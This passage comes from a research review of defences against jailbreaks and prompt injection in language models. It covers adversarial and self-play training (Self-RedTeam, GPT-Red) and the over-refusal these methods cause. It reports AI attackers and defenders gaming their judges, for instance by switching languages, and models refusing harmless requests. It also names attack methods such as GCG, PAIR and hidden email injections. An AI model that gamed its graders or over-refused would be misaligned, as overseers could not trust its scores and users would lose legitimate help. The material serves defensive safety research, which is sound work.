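The relationship was weaker for other programs that add strings, and on some models it disappeared. In many of those cases, training had already brought the success rate close to zero. Results were mixed for attacks that rewrite the request. DeepInception, which sets the request inside nested fictional scenes, stopped working on the two models tested. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite the request and refine it after each failure. Training Vicuna on 20-token strings reduced PAIR's success rate from 84% to 42%, while training on longer, 50-token strings left it higher, at 55%.

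### Attacking the numbers inside the model

Searching for attack text is slow because tokens can't be changed gradually. Inside a language model, each token is represented by an embedding, which can be adjusted by any amount. An attack program can therefore change the embeddings in small steps, just as it changes the colours of an image.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used ten such steps for each harmful request x. The steps find a shift δ that makes a harmful answer more likely, with a limit on how far each token's embedding can move. Training then minimises

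−log P(refusal | x + δ) + log P(harmful answer | x + δ),

where x + δ stands for the shifted embeddings. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. A further term keeps the model useful on ordinary conversations.

R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG strings, used about 128 times as much computation per attack as training on embedding attacks, and 299 times as much over the whole training run. Models trained on embedding attacks became much more resistant to text attacks, including GCG and PAIR, even though their training included no text attacks.

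Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, also attacked the activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model against both kinds of internal attack lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, while ordinary refusal training on the same requests lowered it to 3.9%. Training against the internal attacks also lowered PAIR's success rate, from 8.9% to 3.3%, whereas ordinary refusal training raised it to 14.3%.

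On Llama 2, this method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. A GPU can process many candidate strings at once, so the saving in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold.

Fu and Wang (2026) help explain why training on shifts that correspond to no real text protects against attacks that use text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, they added an embedding step to the linear transformer described above and proved that the bound on its error under attack falls as the shifts in training get larger. The bound also depends on how strongly the embedding step stretches different directions. If it stretches some directions a lot, a change in the input can move the embedding further than any shift in training did. A penalty on uneven stretching gave six real language models a better balance between usefulness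 and resistance to six jailbreaks.

A model that usually resists each text attack can still fail on many requests if an attacker tries several attacks. *MixAT* (2025) counts a request as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds. This measure is closer to robust error than the success rate of any single attack. The table shows results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The last column gives the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered.

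| Attacks in training | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG strings (R2D2) | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding shifts | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewrites and shifts, separately | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Shifts applied to rewrites | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

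Training with rewrites alone or shifts alone left at least 70% of requests breakable, but training with both left 15% to 22.5%. A rewrite changes the meaning and framing of a request in ways that a small shift can't, and the shift then covers many inputs close to the rewrite. Adding GCG strings lowered the figure to 7.5% but took about eight times as much compute.

The percentages move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests only 40 test requests, so small differences mean little. Over-refusal did increase, though, by amounts that varied between models. With shifts applied to rewrites, a Llama 3 model answered only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 98% before training.

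Training on embedding attacks has worked less well against prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that it protected a model no better than training on text attacks from a fixed template. Training on strong text attacks did help. For each training example, the researchers had a language model make 240 attempts at an injection and trained on the best one. This cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with the previous best defence.

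Running a new search for attack text at every training step is still often impractical, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026). But developers can reuse the attacks that an earlier search found. Training on Chen and colleagues' stored attacks, with no new search, lowered attack success rates by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5.

### Learning from pairs

Consistency training starts with requests that the model already refuses when they are stated plainly. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and disguised each in several ways, such as using role-play or surrounding it with a long list of harmless requests. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs,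 depending on the model. They then trained the model, in a single pass, to respond to each disguised request with the refusal it had given to the plain one.

The attack success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on a test called ClearHarm. The test included both kinds of disguise used in training and new ones, so the success rate may be higher than 2.9% for an entirely new attack family.

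A second version trains the model's activations, rather than its answers, to be the same for both prompts. It compares only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable. It was much less effective against jailbreaks than the first version but caused less over-refusal. The rates at which Gemini resisted jailbreaks and answered harmless prompts, each averaged over two tests, are below.

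| What training matches | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Irpan and colleagues included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in training, which developers normally do to limit over-refusal.

Nobody has to write refusals for this method, and the refusals always follow the model's current policy. But the figure of 830 pairs understates the red-teaming involved, because the researchers discarded every disguise that failed. HarmBench has 400 harmful behaviours, so they needed at least two successful disguises per behaviour on average. Irpan and colleagues also warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe if the model answers the plain requests.

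Chen and colleagues used a similar comparison to get more from the same prompt injection data. A common way to train on preferences, called DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. On an attacked input, that original behaviour is exactly what the developer wants to change. Their method, SecPO, instead keeps the model close to an ideal one that satisfies

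P_ideal(answer | attacked input) = P_original(answer | clean input).

The right-hand side is available during training because the developer made the attacked input from the clean one. Changing only this reference cut attack success rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Xhonneux and colleagues had made the same choice in one of their 2024 methods after finding that a reference under attack made training unstable.

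### Stopping after a harmful opening

A model can be trained to recover after a harmful answer has begun without using any disguised requests. Qi and colleagues showed that 256 examples of such recoveries help. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combined this method with training that makes the harmful answer less likely.

They used 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary instructions. To get harmful answers, they first trained a copy of the model on 110 harmful examples until it complied. They then placed the first k tokens of a harmful answer after each request, with k chosen at random, and trained the original model to continue with a refusal. With r for the ratio of the harmful answer's current probability to its original probability, the loss is

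−log P(refusal | request, first k tokens) − (2/β) · log( 1 / (1 + r^β) ),

where β is a positive constant. The second part falls as r falls, but it flattens out once the harmful answer has become very unlikely. This matters because simply pushing its probability down without limit badly damaged the model's general ability. A final version gives more weight to words such as "cannot" that turn an answer into a refusal.

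The table shows attack success rates for a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters. In the multi-turn attack, a conversation moves gradually from a harmless subject to a harmful one.

| Training | Supplied harmful opening | GCG | Multi-turn | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Refusing after harmful openings | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
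| Also making harmful answers less likely | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| Also weighting key words | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

The protection extends to GCG because GCG searches for strings that make a compliant opening likely, and such an opening helps the attacker less if the model can recover from it. The protection hardly extends to multi-turn attacks, perhaps because the training data contained no long conversations. Zhao and colleagues generated the GCG strings against the original model, so an attacker who generated them against the retrained model might do better.

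Training took little compute, and most of the improvement in robustness came in the first of ten passes through the data. But over-refusal tended to fall with further passes.

### Teaching the rule

Training on plain refusals shows a model the right answer but not the reason for it. Wang and colleagues found that their refusal-trained models often failed to give a safe answer even when they had one available, so they replaced the plain refusals with written reasoning. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines for thinking it through, such as working in steps and rating the safety of each step. They kept only the responses that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal. They then removed the guidelines from the prompts and trained their models to produce the reasoning without them.

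The table compares attack success rates for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, always counting one answer per request.

| Attack | 5,000 requests with refusals | 800 requests with reasoning | 5,000 requests with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Published jailbreak templates | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Pretended cipher | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Past tense | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
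| Persuasion | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |

Training on 800 harmful requests with reasoning protected the model better against every attack than training on 5,000 without it. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the 800 examples with reasoning also worked better against all four disguises, but they did worse on plain requests, with a failure rate of 4.0% compared with 1.5% for the 5,000 refusals without reasoning.

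Training a model to reason in steps did little by itself to stop attacks. In a test with 800 requests, the published attack templates worked on 31.5% after refusal training and 30.0% after training on reasoning alone. When the model also checked the safety of its reasoning, the figure fell to 11.0%. In some of the remaining failures, the model rated its own plan as completely unsafe and then carried it out. Requiring the final answer to follow from the rating lowered the figure to 4.5%.

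A model that reasons from guidelines can also use a new one without retraining. PAIR succeeded on 68% of requests to the smaller model, mostly by inventing characters or situations. Adding a guideline about such roles to the prompt cut this to 14%. The refusal-trained model failed 96% of the time with or without the guideline. But Wang and colleagues wrote the guideline after seeing which attacks worked, so the 14% is not an estimate of how often an unforeseen attack would succeed.

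OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published in December 2024, applies the same idea to the company's written safety policies. The model learns the policies and reasons about them before answering. With either method, a developer can replace some examples of a rule with the rule itself. The model still has to recognise that the rule applies, which may be why attacks using persuasion or the past tense remained hard to stop. Wang and colleagues measured usefulness on coding, mathematics and the use of software tools, which would not reveal over-refusal.

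### When longer reasoning helps

If reasoning helps a model apply a rule, letting it reason for longer might substitute for additional training data. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning models resisted many text jailbreaks better when they reasoned for longer. But on images altered to mislead the model, the most reasoning they tried lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

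*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra computation when a model answers helps more if the attacked input resembles something in the training data. A model has to read an input correctly before it can apply a rule, and an attack unlike anything in training can cause a misreading.

The researchers tested this on three related models that take images and text. LLaVA had no training on attacked images, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot. The experiment told each model to trust a correct written description over the image, and repeated that description up to five times instead of lengthening the reasoning. The attack program could change the image, and the researchers counted the steps it needed to succeed. With five repetitions instead of none, the average rose from 25 steps to 63 for Delta2 but only from 6 to 7 for LLaVA. FARE gained little against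 large changes to the image. With changes a quarter of the size, closer to what it had trained on, its average rose from 19 steps to 27.

They also let the models reason before classifying 200 attacked images. Accuracy rose by 11 points for Delta2, 9.5 for FARE and 6.5 for LLaVA. Only the first two gains were statistically significant, but FARE's gain was only six images larger than LLaVA's. Two much larger models without this kind of training gained 0.5 and 5 points, so size alone didn't make reasoning effective.

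This evidence comes almost entirely from images, whereas text jailbreaks are usually easy to read. A past-tense question is ordinary English, so a model can reason about its meaning. A string of meaningless tokens is more like an altered image, and for such strings McDonald and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should train on attacks first and add reasoning afterwards.

### Which costs each approach lowers

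The approaches save on different parts of the bill. The table uses the four costs set out at the start.

| Approach | Distinct requests | Attacks per request | Search | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack strings | No saving shown | No saving | Shorter searches | About a third less time, including the search |
| Embedding or activation attacks | No saving shown | No text attacks needed | More than 100 times less per attack | Little change apart from the search |
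| Consistency pairs | No saving shown | At least two successful disguises on average | No saving | One pass over about 1,000 pairs |
| Harmful openings | 400 used | None needed | None | Most of the gain in one pass |
| Reasoning from rules | 800 beat 5,000 on the smaller model | None needed | None | Longer examples, and longer answers after release |

Only Wang and colleagues compared different numbers of requests, so only their experiment shows directly that a method can reduce the number needed. Their models also had to learn refusal from scratch, while Irpan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues started with chat models that already refused most plain requests. The 400 requests in one row and the 800 in another are therefore not directly comparable.

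Reasoning and internal attacks may work well together because they have different weaknesses. On a Llama 3 chat model, persuasion succeeded 26% of the time after Wang and colleagues' training and 2% against Sheshadri and colleagues' published model. But *MixAT* reports a 22.5% success rate for persuasion against a published model trained with the same internal attacks. A developer choosing between these methods would need to test them with the same requests, number of tries and judge.

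## Training an attacker to supply the data

A model can learn to resist a fixed set of attacks long before it resists others. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, models trained on a fixed set of attacks soon gave almost no harmful answers to them. But one of these models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, answered 51.4% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak.

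Fresh attacks help even when the fixed dataset is good. *DARWIN* (2026) compares guard models trained on equal numbers of attacks. Guards trained on a fixed dataset from the paper's strongest attacker were less robust than guards whose attacker kept writing new attacks during training. Guards were most robust when the attacker also kept developing new strategies. As the attacker's pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies, the success rate of attack families left out of training fell from 54% to 26%. With the pool fixed at 50, the rate was 49%.

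A developer can produce fresh attacks by training one model to attack another while the second learns to resist, an approach called self-play.

### How self-play works

In each round, the attacker writes an attack, the defender answers it, and a judge, usually a third model, decides whether the attacker or the defender succeeded. Reinforcement learning then makes successful attacks and safe answers more likely, and the next round starts with both updated models. This is adversarial training in which the attacker learns to search for the worst member of U(x).

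*Chasing Moving Targets* describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model acts as both attacker and defender. Training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half of them harmful. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful request to hide its aim, or a harmless one to make it look harmful. As defender, it receives only the rewritten request. The attacker is rewarded when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The defender's reward is the reverse, so it can't win by refusing everything.

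The attacker earns a separate reward for keeping a harmful request harmful or a harmless one harmless when it rewrites it. Attackers can easily drift from the original aim, and one that trained alone against a fixed defender kept it in only about 60% of its rewrites.

In theory, self-play can make a model safe against every prompt. Suppose the judge scores harmful answers below zero, plain refusals at zero, and safe, useful answers above zero. The attacker tries to lower the score and the defender tries to raise it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. The defender could score zero by always refusing, so its average score must be at least zero. The attacker already uses the prompts that lower the score most, so the defender's average score on any other prompt must also be at least zero.

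Actual training doesn't reach that point. The attacker tries only a tiny share of possible prompts, so it can't replace the perfect attack oracle that the earlier guarantees assume. The result also assumes that every answer the judge rates as safe is safe.

### Results on refusals

The table shows the share of harmful requests that five chat models answered before and after Self-RedTeam's training. The last model is a version of Llama 3.1 whose refusals had been removed.

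| Model | WildJailbreak disguises, before | After | Human-written jailbreaks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.6% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 86.4% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 74.2% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67.5% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1, refusals removed | 99.1% | 24.0% | 93.7% | 39.6% |

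The Qwen models improved on all nine measures of refusal in the fixed benchmarks, and the standard Llama model improved on eight. The largest relative gains were on plain requests, which most of the models already refused. On one test, the standard Llama model's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

Attacks that adapt to the model remained a problem. The success rate of the rewriting attack PAIR roughly halved on two Qwen models and fell from 30.5% to 18.5% on the third. But Self-RedTeam's training used only single exchanges, and a program that plans an attack over a whole conversation still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time.

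The moving attacker's contribution to this improvement depends on the test. The final 14-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model answered 37.2% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests, compared with 50.5% for a model trained on fixed attacks. On the human-written jailbreaks, the two had nearly equal rates, 10.6% and 10.4%. Both had also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of their answers. Without those conversations, self-play did much better on the human-written jailbreaks too (4.0% against 12.2%), but the quality of ordinary answers dropped sharply. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

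### Why attackers lose variety

Rewarding an attacker only for success pushes it towards whatever works best. Suppose it uses two attack families equally often, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 50% of the time, and each round of training increases a family's share in proportion to its success rate. After 20 rounds, the better family makes up 97% of attacks, but the overall success rate has risen only from 55% to almost 60%. The defender now almost never sees the other family. OpenAI had noticed a similar trade-off in earlier automated attackers, which often either repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work.

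Training the defender alongside the attacker should make the attacks more varied, because the most common attack stops working and the attacker has to find others. That seems to have happened in Self-RedTeam. When an attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic out of 35. When the two trained together through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning.

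In other experiments, the attacks lost variety even though the defender was also learning. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained separate attackers and defenders at Microsoft, also on harmful requests. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of attacks for each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The attacks became strong but similar, which the researchers think may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. Two recent techniques for preserving variety in GRPO didn't solve the problem.

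Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss in three training runs. The attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-mini. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava measured how far apart the eight were in embedding space and divided the total by the same figure for the untrained attacker:

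variety retained = (sum of average distances after training) / (sum of average distances before training).

This ratio first rose in two of the runs, to 1.41 and 1.66, as the attacker explored. After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, it had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs. Over the same period, the success rate of a single attack on the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only success would have thought the red team was steadily improving. Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the confidence intervals around the final ratios less reliable than usual, but the three runs agree closely.

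In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the share of attack examples in the defender's training data that used a hypothetical framing rose from 16% to 56% over six rounds. In later rounds, the defender had learned to favour refusal more strongly on every recent training example the researchers checked, but 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attempts succeeded. The attacks narrowed about as much when the defender didn't learn.

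These results conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Self-RedTeam's 17.8% compares its attacker with one trained against a fixed defender, while Tava compared each attacker with its own starting point. Tava's defender also learned from at most 768 successful attacks out of 36,864 attempts in each run. When a defender falls behind, the same attacks keep working, so training doesn't push the attacker to change its approach.

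Developers can also reward the attacker directly for variety, as *DACE* (2026) does. DACE also keeps training the defender on attacks from earlier rounds so that the defender continues to resist them. It lowered attack success more than MAGIC, an earlier co-training method, in 23 of 27 comparisons across three base models, with little change in how often the models answered harmless requests.

### GPT-Red

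OpenAI used self-play on a far larger scale to build GPT-Red, the attacker it announced in July 2026. According to the *GPT-Red* paper, its training used more compute than any other published safety training run. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained mainly on prompt injection.

The developers made most of the training scenarios by converting tasks they already used to teach models ordinary skills like searching the web, reading email or editing code. The converted version lets the attacker change one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as a single search result or the body of an email. A request to summarise an inbox then tests whether the model obeys an instruction hidden in one of the messages.

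The attacker receives a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. It can try drafts on the defender and study the responses before submitting a final attack. Programs and judge models reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Rejected attacks earn nothing, and valid attacks earn a reward if they achieve the goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.

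A smaller experiment tested whether the attacker needs training at all. OpenAI trained defenders against a fixed model told to write attacks, the same model allowed to try drafts first, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the defender that was most robust to direct prompt injections not used in training, and did so fastest. When only the attacker was trained, it became good at beating the defender it had practised on, but did worse against others and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

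Self-play against a single defender also often ended with a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths, so that no one trick worked on all of them. When an early attacker trained against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed against the others, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. Apart from this test, the evidence that the attacks became varied again comes from reading them, so it can't be compared with Tava's ratio.

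The finished attacker also worked outside its training scenarios. On an internal copy of a public prompt injection competition, it successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*.

### How far the protection extends

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It measured how often each attack succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. For further tests, it held back one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. The table compares these results with its other results.

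| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, held-out datasets and held-out domain | 11% to just under 50% |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from the competition | under 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections overall | 0.05% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of at least 220. The stronger half contains only attacks that had already worked well, while the 0.05% is an average over all attempts, but this selection explains at most a factor of two. If 11% of the stronger half succeed, at least 5.5% of the whole set must succeed, even if every weaker attack fails.

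Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between the attacks and tasks. The 0.05% figure covers only direct injections, where the attack arrives in a chat message and is often meant to make the model break a simple rule, such as never revealing a PIN. The tests in the top row use indirect injections, which are hidden in material the agent has to read to do its job, and some of these tests used datasets or a domain missing from training. Label errors, which OpenAI notes can prevent any model from reaching a perfect score, also inflate the failure rates somewhat.

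The top row is more informative for a developer worried about new attacks. The 0.05% is a rate per attempt, so an attacker who can try repeatedly has better odds. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do much better. In *DARWIN*, an attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against a guard from the 50-strategy stage.

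The human attacks are an even easier test because they come from a fixed collection written in 2025 against other models. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the imitation-reasoning attacks, while GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2%. That is a large improvement against a known family of attacks, but the two models differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red.

### Refusals in GPT-Red's training

GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, where it tries to steer a conversation towards forbidden help in one message or over several. For example, a conversation might start with debugging software and move to writing malware. A judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it.

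Two filters limit what counts as a valid jailbreak. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation or similar change, since the answer would give the attacker nothing new. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. This keeps the training realistic, but it presumably also excludes meaningless token strings, which real attackers can use.

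The paper tests GPT-5.6's robustness only against prompt injection, and it lists jailbreaks among the areas where GPT-Red has had less training. OpenAI's other publications show that automated attackers matter for refusals too, but don't measure their effect separately. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming to improve the safeguards around the model. For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into the model itself, tested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, and ran new rounds with its latest attackers. Most published measurements of self-play for refusals therefore come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

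### What developers still have to supply

A trained attacker produces many attacks but no new requests. Each of Tava's runs produced its 36,864 attacks from only 96 harmful requests, or 384 per request. Self-play replaces much of the work of collecting attacks with compute, but people still have to choose the requests and goals. If the attacker never receives a goal involving financial fraud, for example, its training doesn't reward it for finding weaknesses there.

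For prompt injection, developers can take many of these choices from existing agent tasks. Any task in which an agent reads outside material can become a training scenario, and it is usually clear that the agent should finish the task and ignore the planted instruction. As OpenAI trains its models on more kinds of work, it gets more scenarios for GPT-Red. Refusal training has no comparable source, so somebody has to decide which requests are harmful, what a safe answer looks like and how much detail is too much, and the judge has to apply those decisions to millions of answers.

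The judge's errors then become part of the training data. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for causing it and the defender never learns to avoid it. If the judge counts a harmless answer as harmful, the attacker learns to provoke that mistake. Some of OpenAI's attackers found such loopholes. When the rules banned Unicode symbols, one asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic check counted as a violation. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add a rule against attackers that wrote the harmful answer themselves, and another against defenders that could fool the judge by switching languages.

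A better judge helps, though the gain in Self-RedTeam was modest. Replacing its judge with a newer one improved eight of eleven safety measures on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and cut the share of WildJailbreak's disguised requests that the model answered from 48.9% to 44.1%. The Self-RedTeam models also improved when scored by judges that weren't used in training, so the gains didn't come only from learning what one judge rewards. But different judges can make the same mistakes, and people would have to check a sample of answers to find them.

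## Harmless requests the training set must also contain

A model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken, so Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red also reward the defender for being useful. Refusal training on a fixed dataset needs a similar balance, with disguised harmful requests for the model to refuse and harmless requests that resemble them for it to answer.

Attack success rate can't reveal over-refusal because it measures only responses to harmful requests. *SoK* (2026) compares jailbreak defences on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Two defences had an attack success rate of 0% but refused every harmless prompt. Their overall accuracy was 44%, the share of test prompts that were harmful.

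Harmful requests are rare in real use. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a model wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones, then out of 100,000 requests it wrongly refuses 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Even if it also refuses all 100 harmful requests, 91% of its refusals are mistakes. XSTest, with 250 harmless prompts, is too small to rule out such a model. If the model had a 1% chance of refusing each prompt, it would have an 8% chance of answering all of them.

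Proportions matter in training too. Suppose role-play is ten times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. In a training set with equal numbers of each, 91% of role-play requests are harmful. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful after release, that figure drops to 1%. A model could therefore do well in training by refusing role-play, but after release almost all the role-play requests it refused would be harmless. Developers can fix this by making role-play equally common in both groups, so that it is no longer evidence of harm. They don't need 999 harmless examples for every harmful one.

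### How over-refusal is learned

Training a model to refuse one request also changes how it responds to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe the effect of a training step on request x as roughly

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x),

where x′ is another request. K is large when the same changes to the model's parameters would affect its answers to both requests.

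Researchers fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals, following the recipe of Bianchi and colleagues. K between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful stayed high throughout training, so refusals of both rose together. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests but also refused more than 20% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. Partway through training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even ordinary prompts.

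Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the cues that lead models to refuse harmless requests. One harmful training request asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but training also pairs them with a refusal. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers.

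To extract them, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep everything else, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the cleaned-up version. They also made three sets of rewordings, each less similar to that version than the last. The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests after its original refusals were removed and it learned to refuse again by imitation. The weight α divides training between refusals and helpful answers, as in the earlier formula for adversarial training.

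| Harmless test request | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | Refusals and helpful answers (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up training request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded with the same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

After training on refusals alone, the model refused almost everything, so a request's similarity to the training data hardly mattered. The last column is better evidence for triggers, because there refusals became less common as similarity fell.

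Xue and colleagues also compared activations inside a Llama 2 model. Everyday requests that the model refused were closer to the extracted triggers than the ones it answered were. This is a correlation, but it fits Lu and colleagues' explanation.

A harmless cue that triggers refusals can be a sign of a legitimate purpose. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that models refused more requests about criminal cases when the prompt was attributed to a lawyer or a supreme court. Rewording the attribution didn't remove the effect. Jailbreaks often include claims of professional authority too, which may be how the models learned to associate such claims with harm.

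### Harmless examples that resemble the attacks

If harmless cues cause over-refusal, the most useful harmless examples should contain those cues. Xue and colleagues compared 248 examples built from such cues against about 22,000 ordinary instructions. They trained Llama 3 either by having it imitate refusals or by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Before training | Imitation, ordinary | Imitation, matched | Reinforcement learning, ordinary | Reinforcement learning, matched |
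|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Hard over-refusal test, refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Plain harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

The matched examples reduced over-refusal with both methods, but the imitation results probably exaggerate the benefit because the baseline was unusually poor. That model refused 96% of school maths problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions. Reinforcement learning gives a fairer comparison. With that method, the matched examples cut refusals of harmless counterparts from 67% to 18%, but the model also answered three times as many harmful requests.

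Xue and colleagues write that their method made models refuse harmless requests less often than before training. But on every test of harmless requests, the Llama 3 model trained by imitation refused more often than it had before training.

The examples had to be close matches. With examples built from the less similar rewordings, the imitation-trained model refused 55% to 60% of everyday requests, about as many as with ordinary instructions.

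The closest matches for jailbreaks are harmless requests with the same kind of disguise, which WildJailbreak also includes. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured their effect on a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 WildJailbreak attacks and kept the 2,388 that succeeded only some of the time. They trained the model on half of these, paired with its own safe answers. In some runs, they alternated the attacks with an equal number of disguised harmless requests, paired with helpful answers.

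| Training data | Attacks that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused | Ordinary harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest 1,194 attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| The same attacks and 1,194 disguised harmless requests | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random 1,194 attacks and the same harmless requests | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on attacks alone taught the model to refuse most requests that looked like jailbreaks. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts had much less effect, raising refusals of disguised harmless requests to only 32.4%. Adding disguised harmless requests reversed much of the increase in over-refusal, but even the better mixture left it above its level before training.

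The mixtures let more attacks through than training on attacks alone, so Gupta and colleagues aren't quite right to call them strictly better trade-offs. The choice depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a wrong refusal. Selecting which attacks to train on involves the same trade-off. The hardest half gave more protection than a random half but caused more over-refusal of disguised requests.

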